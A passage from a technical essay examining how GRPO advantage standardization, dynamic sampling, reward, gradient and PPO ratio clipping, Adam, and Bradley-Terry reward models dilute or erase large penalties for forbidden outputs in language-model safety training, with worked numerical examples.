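Rewards usually include terms besides the penalty, such as a small bonus for good formatting. Suppose all eight completions are violations with P = 1,000 and one earns a formatting bonus of 0.1, so its reward is −999.9 and the others get −1,000. After standardization, the well-formatted violation has an advantage of +2.65 and the rest have −0.38. A single refusal among seven violations would also have an advantage of +2.65, so GRPO reinforces well-formatted nerve-agent instructions as strongly as it would a refusal, however small the bonus. Wang traces a training collapse in GRPO agents to this amplification of small reward differences in groups where every attempt failed.

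Without the division, the tidy violation's advantage is no longer amplified, at only +0.0875 compared with +875 for a refusal, but it is still positive when it should be negative. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever it beats its group's average, even if it is far from acceptable. To prevent this, they set the baseline to the group mean or a fixed threshold for acceptable answers, whichever is higher.

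This method suits a prohibition well. With a threshold of −1, each of the eight violations has an advantage of about −999, which preserves both the size and the category. The method also limits the side effects of a single violation on the seven harmless answers in its group, which get +1 each instead of +125. But developers would have to avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.033 in the example with the formatting bonus and would turn −999 into about −30,000. Garg and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B models that judge solutions to coding and math problems. Models trained with it on one subject did better on the other than models trained with GRPO, but the experiments did not include safety penalties.

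### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025) introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The trainer generates 16 answers to each prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until it has 512 prompts with both correct and wrong answers. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of *DAPO*'s components.

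The amount of extra generation that dynamic sampling requires depends on how rare mixed groups are. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. In one setup in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), the model initially solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, and the trainer had to sample about 50 times as many prompts as it kept. With a violation rate of 0.001 and groups of eight, a trainer would have to sample about 125 times as many prompts as it kept. The effect on accuracy also varies. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training with dynamic sampling reached its best accuracy around step 75, after which training without it did better.

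For a rare violation, the extra sampling ensures that every group in the batch contains both the violation and an alternative. For a common violation, dynamic sampling discards the groups in which every completion is a violation, which already produced no penalty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling never restores a signal on hard prompts and tilts training toward those of middling difficulty. A prompt for which all eight completions are violations is the safety equivalent of a hard prompt.

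*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that filtering also amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers far more than that of right ones on hard prompts. At a violation rate of 0.99 and G = 8, only 7% of violations fall in mixed groups. Keeping only those groups makes the average advantage of a violation about 15 times as large but barely changes the average for a refusal. The model then learns mainly to avoid the particular violations it sampled.

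*DAPO* filters groups by their number of correct answers, so it discards an all-wrong group even if a length penalty makes the rewards differ. A filter that checks only whether rewards vary would keep the group of eight violations in which one earned a formatting bonus, and training would reinforce that violation. Developers who filter for safety should therefore check whether the violation labels differ within a group.

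### Penalizing uniform groups

Mean subtraction cancels any shift in the rewards, so a negative shift only has an effect if it is applied after mean subtraction or replaces it. Nie and colleagues replace it with fixed values of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. In a logged run, 69% of the groups were uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong. Ordinary standardized advantages raised accuracy from 25.5% to 28.4%, while the fixed values raised it to 73.8%. With groups of eight, the two methods reached 81.7% and 85.8% respectively, so doubling the group size removed most of the difference between them.

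*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead includes one imagined answer with the highest possible reward when computing each group's mean and standard deviation. With eight violations at −P and an imagined answer at 0, the mean is −8P/9 and the standard deviation is P√8/9, so each violation gets −1/√8, or −0.35. The group now has a negative signal, but P cancels again. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10.0% with GRPO to 10.9%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53% to 60%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds several imagined rewards when uniform groups become too common. This cut the rate of uniform groups from 28–45% to 11–18% and improved accuracy on math benchmarks by four to six points.

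RL-ZVP, the method of Le and colleagues, gives every token in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, with larger penalties where the model's uncertainty was lower. On six math benchmarks, its accuracy was four points higher than GRPO's on average and up to 8.6 points higher. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, applies RL-ZVP to the roughly 5% of groups that were still uniform after other measures. RL-ZVP also does not use P, so a forbidden answer and a clumsy one get the same penalties if the model's uncertainty was the same for both.

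Feng and colleagues penalize wrong answers more heavily when the policy gave them higher probability, and then normalize the rewards. If they normalize over the group as usual, the advantages in a group of eight violations still sum to zero, so the least probable violations get positive advantages. This encourages exploration in mathematics, where the next attempt might be right, but in safety training it could teach the model unusual ways to violate the rule.

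Simply putting −P back into these groups could destabilize training. Nan and colleagues report that training can collapse when wrong answers have a fixed advantage of −1 and correct ones +0.1, and that instability grows with the ratio between the two. Nie and colleagues used fixed values of equal magnitude, which worked. A penalty of 1,000 alongside rewards around 1 would make the ratio about 1,000 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in the setting that collapsed.

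A purely negative signal also does not steer the model toward any particular alternative. Suppose a prompt elicits one violation 60% of the time, another 39.9% and a refusal 0.1%. If training eliminates the first violation and keeps the ratio between the other two probabilities the same, the refusal rises to just 0.25% and the second violation to 99.75%. A real network might generalize from one violation to the other, but the reward does not ensure this.

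### Adding a safe answer

Replacing one of the eight violations with a known-safe completion, such as a refusal, gives that completion a positive advantage and the seven remaining violations negative ones, so the update has the direction it lacked. Without division by the standard deviation, the size of these advantages also depends on P again. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) does this for all-wrong groups by reusing an earlier correct answer to the same prompt, if there is one. If a prompt has only ever produced violations, developers would need to write a safe answer or take one from another model. They could also try sampling more randomly, as *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does by raising the temperature on prompts that stop producing mixed groups.

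Lee and colleagues warn that a stronger model's answer may be very different from anything the trained model would produce, and that treating it as the trained model's own sample makes the policy drift. They put the stronger model's answer in the prompt, next to a wrong one, and let the trained model write its own. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) keeps answers from outside the model out of the reinforcement learning term and adds a separate loss that trains the model to imitate them on prompts where all of its own answers are wrong.

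Researchers tested most of these remedies on mathematics, where a wrong answer is only a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues tested safety directly, and the gains did not carry over. They averaged the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower scores are better. Qwen3-8B scored 15.5% with GRPO, 16.1% with NGRPO, and 16.1% or higher with two other GRPO variants.

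The paper's own method, which imitates safe reference answers alongside GRPO and treats harmful and benign prompts differently, scored 1.9%. The reference answers probably account for much of this result, since supervised training on the same data, without reinforcement learning, reached 4.5%. In a step-by-step comparison, adding them raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%. A version that treated harmful and benign prompts differently but had no reference answers also reached 50%, although its final error was 4.7%. Adding the reference answers also raised needless refusals from 10.2% to 14.4%. Rewarding usefulness on benign prompts and applying the KL term only to those prompts reduced needless refusals to 1.2%.

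## Limits on rewards, gradients and probability ratios

Standardization shrinks a large penalty by dividing it. Training software also contains caps, which leave small values unchanged and reduce large ones to a fixed limit. Caps on the reward, the advantage, the gradient and PPO's probability ratio can each limit a penalty's effect, and a single training run may include all four.

### Clipping the reward

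Reward clipping became common through research on video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one network design and one learning rate for seven games whose scores differ greatly in scale. To make this work, the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling rewards of different sizes apart.

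In the running example, this rule gives the violation a reward of −1 whatever P is. It also gives −1 to the clumsy answer, whose reward was −0.1, so the rule erases both the size of the penalty and the distinction between a violation and a clumsy answer. Clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 erases only the size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes this loss in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost and eating a pellet have the same clipped reward although the ghost is worth far more points. But without clipping or adaptive rescaling of the learning targets, the researchers could not find a step size that suited all games, because updates were far too small in some and far too large in others.

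Clipping also changes the agent's objective. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all rewards are larger than 1, an agent with clipped rewards maximizes how often it is rewarded and ignores the total. Similarly, if all penalties exceed the clipping limit, the agent minimizes the number of violations regardless of their severity. That may suit a developer who considers all violations equally forbidden, but it causes problems when violations compete with ordinary rewards. The more forthcoming style of answering described earlier, with its occasional violations, had an expected gain of 1 − P/100 per answer. If the trainer clips rewards at −10, the gain is 0.9 for every P above 10, and training should reinforce the style even if the developers set P to 1,000.

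RLHF trainers often standardize before they clip. Zheng and colleagues give the formula as

clip((r − mean)/std, −δ, δ)

where δ is the largest standardized reward that the trainer allows in either direction. Take the earlier batch of 512 scores with a typical spread of 1.66, in which a lone penalty of 10 became −5.8 and a penalty of 1,000 became −22.6. With δ = 5, both become −5, as does any reward more than about 8.5 points below the average. Clipping thus removes the fourfold difference that batch standardization had left. In a group of eight, where no standardized reward can exceed 2.65, the same clip never does anything.

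Clipping after normalization also doesn't restore the differences between harmless answers, because the penalty has already inflated the standard deviation. In the earlier batch of 64 groups, a penalty of 1,000 narrowed the gap between the best and worst harmless answers to 0.014. If the trainer had clipped raw rewards at −10 before normalizing, the gap would have been 1.25 for any larger P.

### Clipping the advantage

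A trainer can apply the same cap to advantages, and Zheng and colleagues report that this has similar effects. The violation's advantage then stops at the limit, but it still multiplies the gradient, so training continues to discourage the violation.

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, put the cap inside the objective. They multiply each token's advantage by its probability ratio and clip the product to the range from −α to α. The objective is flat outside that range, so a token whose product falls outside it has zero gradient and no effect on the update.

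With α = 3 and mean subtraction alone, the largest penalty in the running example has the least effect. At P = 1, all eight completions contribute to the first update. At P = 10, the violation has an advantage of −8.75 and stops contributing, so only the harmless completions, at +1.25 each, still push probability away from it. At P = 1,000, the harmless completions have advantages of +125 and also stop contributing, so the model learns nothing from the group.

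Huang, Liu and Chen avoided this in their GRPO experiments because the advantages were standardized and the limits were higher than the largest possible advantage. They used α = 2 for groups of four, where the largest possible advantage is 1.73, and α = 3 for groups of eight, where it is 2.65. On math benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO and by 1.6 to 4.0 points over PPO. They introduced the clip partly to reduce the influence of a few tokens with very large negative products, which they had noticed on easy prompts. A rare violation on a usually harmless prompt would be one of these extremes, so this method needs particular care in safety training.

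### Gradient clipping and Adam

The gradient of a batch is a vector with one entry for each of the model's parameters, and its norm is the vector's length. In gradient-norm clipping, the trainer sets a limit c and, if the norm exceeds it, multiplies every entry by c divided by the norm. This reduces the norm to c and preserves the gradient's direction. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient clipping as standard practice.

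Suppose c = 1, the ordinary completions in a batch contribute a gradient of length 0.6, and one violation contributes a gradient of length 0.08P at right angles to it. At P = 10, the total length is exactly 1, so clipping leaves the gradient unchanged. At P = 1,000, the total is about 80, and the trainer divides everything by 80. The violation's contribution rises from 0.8 to 1.0, while that of the ordinary completions falls from 0.6 to 0.0075. As with batch standardization, a larger penalty mostly reduces what the model learns from the rest of the batch.

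Clipping each batch separately can reverse the direction of training. Suppose 49 batches each push the model toward the forthcoming style with strength 0.6, and a fiftieth contains a violation that pushes against it with strength 80. Without clipping, the sum is 50.6 against the style. With c = 1, the fiftieth batch's strength is reduced to 1, and the sum is 28.4 in favor. This affects rare violations most, because each one has to offset many batches that contain no violation.

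The optimizer then converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Adam, the usual choice, and gradient-norm clipping among the components that suffice for PPO even without its ratio limit. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m of the gradient g and v of its square. With common settings, the update rules are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

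v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = −learning rate × m/√v

plus a tiny constant in the denominator and a correction for the first few steps. If a developer multiplies the whole loss by 100, m grows 100-fold and v grows 10,000-fold, so √v also grows 100-fold and the step stays the same. A constant rescaling of the loss therefore has almost no effect under Adam.

Raising P alone does not rescale the whole loss, because the helpfulness rewards and the KL term keep their size. But if violations supply most of the gradient in every batch, a larger P nearly rescales the whole gradient, and Adam cancels most of that change. This can happen even with a method that only subtracts the mean and so keeps P in the advantages. Adam changes the length of the steps but preserves the balance between the terms of the loss, so it does not move the point at which the penalty and the KL term offset each other.

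A rare spike is different because v has not yet adjusted to it. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long had a typical size of 1, so that v is about 1, and then a batch with a violation produces a gradient of K.

| K | First step, in learning rates | Total movement caused by the spike | Size of ordinary steps just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 3% |

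The total is about ten times the first step because m decays gradually and keeps moving the parameter. Raising K from 10 to 100 roughly triples the movement, but raising it to 1,000 adds very little more. The last column is more worrying because, after a spike of 1,000, v is so large that ordinary updates shrink to a thirtieth of their size. The spike's contribution to v takes about 7,000 updates to fall back to the ordinary level, or about 200 if v decays faster, with a decay factor of 0.95 instead of 0.999. Gradient-norm clipping limits K before it reaches Adam, which protects later training but also removes what remained of the penalty's size.

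### PPO's limit on the probability ratio

Let ρ be a token's probability ratio, its current probability divided by its probability when the batch was generated. For each token with advantage A, PPO and GRPO maximize

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ε is usually 0.2. Take a token from a violation with A = −2.65. At ρ = 0.9, the two terms are equal, and lowering ρ further improves the objective. At ρ = 0.7, the left term is −1.86 and the right term is 0.8 × −2.65 = −2.12. The minimum selects the right term, which doesn't change with ρ, so the gradient is zero. At ρ = 1.5, the minimum selects the left term, −3.98, and the gradient remains.

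| Advantage | Ratio above 1 | Ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Training raises the token's probability until ρ = 1.2, then the gradient is zero | Training raises the probability, with no cutoff |
| Negative | Training lowers the probability, with strength ρ times the advantage and no upper bound | Training lowers the probability until ρ = 0.8, then the gradient is zero |

*Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) states the cutoffs in the same way. The cutoff at 0.8 depends only on the sign of the advantage. An advantage of −875 produces a larger gradient than −2.65 and may bring the ratio to the cutoff in fewer updates, but once the ratio falls below 0.8, both gradients are zero.

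Now suppose that a violation depends on one token with a probability of 0.1, and that the developers want to reduce this to 0.000001, or one in a million. If every round stops exactly at the limit, the probability after n rounds is 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ. The required reduction is 100,000-fold, and

ln(100,000) / −ln(0.8) = 11.51 / 0.223 = 51.6

so it takes at least 52 rounds, whether P is 10 or 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the policy samples the token in every round, which becomes less likely each time. The token's probability starts at 0.1 and falls to about one in 876,000 before the last of the 52 rounds. Completing all the rounds would take about 4.4 million attempts on average. For a rare violation, this shortage of samples is probably a greater obstacle than the ratio limit.

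The limit is also much looser for common violations. If the violating token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative is a refusal at 0.01, one round can lower the violation's probability to 0.792 and raise the refusal's to 0.208, about a 21-fold increase.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the reductions multiply over a long output. If training lowers each of 52 tokens to 0.8 times its earlier probability, the text becomes about 100,000 times less likely in one round. For 200 tokens the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁹. But these figures apply to one exact wording. The model could give the same nerve-agent instructions in many other words, and lowering the probability of one wording may simply shift probability to another. If the first token in effect determines whether the model refuses, the probability of the whole category falls mainly with that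 token, and the estimate of 52 rounds is more accurate. Real violations fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how well the network generalizes from one wording to the rest.

Ratio clipping slows the suppression of a violation, whereas reward clipping permanently changes the objective. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, so training can resume where it stopped.

### When the limit does not hold

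On the first update to a batch, the policy has not yet changed, so ρ is 1 and the limit is inactive. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this update is the ordinary policy gradient, with the full advantage. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the limit never takes effect. Even with several updates, it may matter little. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average in its RLHF runs, and that removing it did no harm. But that average covers ordinary completions, and tokens with huge advantages move the most and would reach the limit first.

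The ratio also isn't always 1 at the start. Many systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding differences give the two slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) compared two such programs running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For 11.5% of sampled tokens, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, a quarter of the way to the usual limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these discrepancies vary most for improbable tokens. Some tokens of a rare violation could therefore start a round below 0.8 and get no gradient. Recomputing the old probabilities in the training program avoids the initial gap, but in tests by Qi and colleagues, runs that applied the limit to ratios based on recomputed probabilities collapsed.

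A single large step can overshoot the limit. The cutoff removes the gradient once ρ is below 0.8, but the objective doesn't prevent one step from carrying ρ from 0.95 to 0.1, and a zero gradient doesn't raise it again. Updates from other completions can also keep lowering the same token's probability. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with ε = 0.1 and observed ratios from 0.007 to 4.48. The ratios spread further with more passes over each batch. At a ratio of 0.007 per round, the probability of the token in the example would fall from 0.1 to below one in a million in three rounds. Overshooting is one way a large P can still have a larger effect, unless gradient clipping and Adam have already limited the step.

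Clipping sets no upper bound on the push against a token when its advantage is negative and its probability ratio is above 1. This can happen when updates from other completions make a violation's token more probable during the round. If the token has become ten times as probable, the push against it is ten times the advantage. That seems desirable for a forbidden word, but under GRPO the harmless words in a violation share its advantage and can be pushed down just as strongly. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that a few such tokens can dominate an update and suppress useful reasoning steps.

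### Other limits for negative advantages

Researchers have proposed several replacements for PPO's limit. The table shows how strongly each one pushes down the probability of a token with a negative advantage, as a multiple of the advantage's size, with ε = 0.2.

| Method | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | 0 | ρ, unbounded |
| Dual clipping | 0 | ρ up to 3, then 0 |
| All-quadrant clipping | 0 | ρ up to 1.2, then 0 |
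| CISPO | ρ | ρ up to a cap, then the cap |
| Gradient-preserving clipping | 0.8 | ρ, unbounded |
| Divergence limit | ρ, or 0 if the probability has shifted too far | ρ, unbounded |

**Dual clipping** limits the loss of a token with a negative advantage to c times the advantage's size. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula with c = 3. Once a token in a violation has become more than three times as probable, the loss is flat, and the token gets no correction from that sample until the next batch. In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine this loss with a penalty for invalid tool calls. They subtract the penalty from the advantage after group normalization, so normalization doesn't rescale it, but the limits in the loss still apply.

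Liu and Chen's own method, **all-quadrant clipping**, is stricter and cuts off the correction at 1.2. Their Qwen3-4B model averaged 38.3% accuracy on three math competitions, 1.8 points above the best alternative, and kept a wider variety of solutions than GRPO. In mathematics, a word in a wrong answer often isn't what made the answer wrong, so it makes sense to limit the penalty on it. There is less reason to do so when an output breaks a prohibition, at least for the words that make it a violation.

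**CISPO**, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps the probability ratio ρ that weights each token's gradient but keeps the gradient itself. Training can keep lowering the probability of a violation's token after ρ falls below 0.8, although the gradient's weight shrinks with ρ and at ρ = 0.01 is a hundredth of its initial value.

**Gradient-preserving clipping** preserves more of P than PPO does. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) object that PPO's cutoff makes a model sample similar bad answers repeatedly before it corrects them, the same delay as in the 52-round example. Their method holds the weight at 0.8 however far the ratio has fallen, so an advantage of −875 keeps its full effect relative to one of −2.65 throughout the round. They report better and more stable results than with a raised upper limit. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on AIME 2024,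 though that score reflects the whole training pipeline, including 1.5 million worked examples. The method also has no natural point at which it stops pushing a bad answer's probability down, since a probability can always fall further. Wang and colleagues make the same point about plain likelihood reduction, whose loss has no lower bound.

The harm done by a large penalty seems to depend on how probable the token was. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. Training without a limit collapsed, and so did CISPO. To find the cause, they blocked only updates with negative advantages where the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, though these were at most 0.5% of all updates. They suggest that harsh penalties on tokens the model considers probable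 can damage what it has learned.

Their **divergence limit** therefore measures the absolute change in a token's probability, whereas PPO uses the ratio. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which PPO permits, but the absolute change is 0.19. A fall from 0.1 to one in a million is a change of less than 0.1, so it never triggers a limit set at 0.1 or higher, and the requirement of 52 rounds disappears. Training can then suppress rare violations as fast as samples and step sizes allow, while the limit still restrains changes to common ones, where a sudden change is riskier.

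The method outperformed GRPO on math benchmarks. It also raised scores from a learned reward model faster and further in two RLHF experiments, one of them on HH-RLHF, a dataset that includes harmlessness comparisons. Qi and colleagues did not report violation rates. In a separate test on improbable tokens, they found that removing only the lower limit sped up early learning but later made the model's outputs too uniform. Relaxing both limits worked best.

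Reusing each batch many times makes the problem worse. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates per batch. With the usual probability ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but leveled off early because more and more tokens fell outside the limits. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly, then collapsed after the ratios of tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply.

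Training was stable when Tian and colleagues excluded the tokens that followed the most heavily suppressed ones, but it still collapsed when they excluded only the suppressed tokens, so those were not the main cause. Once a model is very unlikely to begin an answer in a certain way, it rarely reaches the rest of that answer, yet training keeps lowering the probability of every later word. Their remedy drops a whole response with a negative advantage as soon as one of its tokens has become 10,000 times less probable. Together with the wider range, this matched or exceeded GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models, and training took about two-thirds of the time. Under such a rule, a sampled violation would stop affecting training once the model had almost stopped producing its opening, however large the penalty was.

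## What pairwise comparisons can tell a reward model

Standardization and clipping act on a penalty that someone has already specified as a number. A reward model trained on comparisons instead learns the penalty for a violation, as the gap between its scores for the violation and for acceptable answers.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Let r₁ and r₂ be the reward model's scores for two completions of the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first to

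P(first beats second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, this means minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's representation of the last token into a score. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry likelihood as this reward model.

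### Scores without a zero

Now pick any number c(x) for each prompt x and add it to the scores of all completions of that prompt. For a winner w and a loser l,

(r_w + c(x)) − (r_l + c(x)) = r_w − r_l = Δ

Changing c(x) doesn't change any pair's Δ or its loss, so comparison data cannot determine c(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. For example, a reward model may give a score of −3 to nerve-agent instructions on one prompt and to the best available answer on another.

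Statisticians usually remove this freedom from the Bradley–Terry model by constraining the scores, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) explains. But one constraint is enough only if comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items, according to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). Annotators in RLHF compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links answers to different prompts, and each prompt has its own free constant.

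The network still has to output a number, so c(x) comes from its initial weights and what it learned on other prompts. The resulting c(x) is better than noise. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six released reward models, three trained on pairs and three on absolute ratings. It pooled the responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings, and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. Annotators had rated the kept responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

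These levels are too unstable to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that shift may reflect better answers in HelpSteer2, but a developer who blocked everything below a fixed score would be applying a different standard to each dataset.

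The missing zero matters most when both completions are violations. Suppose two completions give instructions for making a nerve agent, but one leaves out a step, and the annotator prefers it as less bad. On another prompt, about photosynthesis, the annotator prefers a concise explanation to a wordy one. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the winner's score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the loser's. If all four scores start at 0, training pushes both winners up and both losers down with strength 0.5. If the scores can move independently and training stops at Δ = 4.6, the incomplete nerve-agent instructions and the concise explanation both score +2.3. A trainer that uses the batch average as its baseline would then reinforce both.

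If annotators compared a refusal with the incomplete recipe and preferred the refusal, the reward model would learn to score the refusal highest for that prompt. Without that comparison, the refusal's score depends on how well the reward model generalizes from refusals to other prompts. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by showing annotators at least one acceptable answer to every dangerous prompt.

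### Saturation

The gradient weights each pair by 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. This weight shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the annotator's choice.

| Score difference Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Gradient weight 1 − σ(Δ) | Updates needed to reach Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 14 |
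| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 760 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 110,000 |

The last column assumes that the trainer adjusts the two scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. Beyond the first few points, each additional point of gap takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. A gap of 1,000, the penalty in the running example, would take about e^1000 times as many updates as a gap of 1. A real network can move faster because many pairs update the same parameters, but no realistic amount of training would produce a gap that large.

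This flattening, called saturation, is useful for ranking. A pair in the wrong order at Δ = −5 has a weight of 0.993, so training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks incorrectly. But once a violation scores 5 points below a refusal, widening the gap to 10 barely reduces the loss. Released reward models reach this range. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) found that, in two of them, preference probabilities below 10% or above 90% were not uncommon.

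PPO or GRPO receives the raw score, without the sigmoid, so a gap the reward model has learned reaches the optimizer at full size. But the sigmoid's saturation limits how wide that gap can become during reward model training.

If annotators disagree, the gap has a natural end point. When a fraction p of them choose the winner, the derivative of the average loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero at

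Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

When labels are unanimous, p = 1 and no finite Δ minimizes the loss. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so something other than the data has to limit Δ, such as the length of training. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

Regularization can also determine the score gap Δ. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a version of the loss that adds λ times the square of each score. For one unanimous pair, the scores settle where 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ, so Δ is 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. The gap is the same whether the rejected completion contains a misspelling or a recipe for nerve gas. The squared terms also fix c(x) by placing zero halfway between the two scores, even if both completions are violations.

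### Agreement and severity

Defenders of pairwise training can reasonably reply that annotators are rarely unanimous, and that the formula for Δ converts their rate of agreement into a reward gap. Agreement of 99% implies Δ = 4.6, and 99.9% implies 6.9. If annotators reject violations more reliably than they reject clumsy answers, the reward model should learn a wider gap for violations without anyone supplying P. At β = 1, the extra 2.3 points make the violation about ten times rarer at the optimum.

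The formula, though, measures how reliably judges can tell two answers apart. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Judges would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

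Suppose each judge perceives an answer's true value plus random noise of scale q. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) shows that the probability of choosing the better answer is then σ(gap/q), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' true values. We can therefore infer only the ratio of gap to noise from the choices. A gap of 5 with noise of 1 and a gap of 5,000 with noise of 1,000 both produce 99.3% agreement.

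Judges can agree less when an error is more severe. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer that overlooks a fatal drug interaction may win half its comparisons because most judges miss the problem, and the reward model then learns a gap near zero. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate the value of an answer from the attention judges paid to it or from their default habits, such as favoring a familiar format, so collecting more votes of the same kind does not help.

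Khorasani and colleagues also used HelpSteer3, where annotators grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, to check how agreement relates to reported strength. They withheld one annotator's vote and, where all the others agreed on the winner, tested whether the withheld vote matched. It matched 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, in all 1,864 cases at medium strength, and in all 2,065 at high strength. Requiring the other annotators to agree inflates these rates. Still, reported strength continued to rise after agreement reached 100%, so the agreement rate could no longer be used to distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

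The number of comparisons also limits how large a gap the data can reveal. With a true gap of 10, we would expect about one dissenting vote in 22,000, and with a gap of 1,000, one in 10⁴³⁴. Preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so a reward model has to infer frequencies from similar pairs. Careless mistakes lower the limit further. If annotators click the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons, agreement never exceeds 99%, and the data support no gap above 4.6, however severe the violation.

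Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm that sees only which answer won can select the best available model for every possible set of preferences. A model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt may lose to a model that polishes the wording on two others, because each improvement counts as one win. They propose also asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and labeling took about 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The amounts recover the size of a preference but not the missing zero point, because each one measures the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) still cancels.

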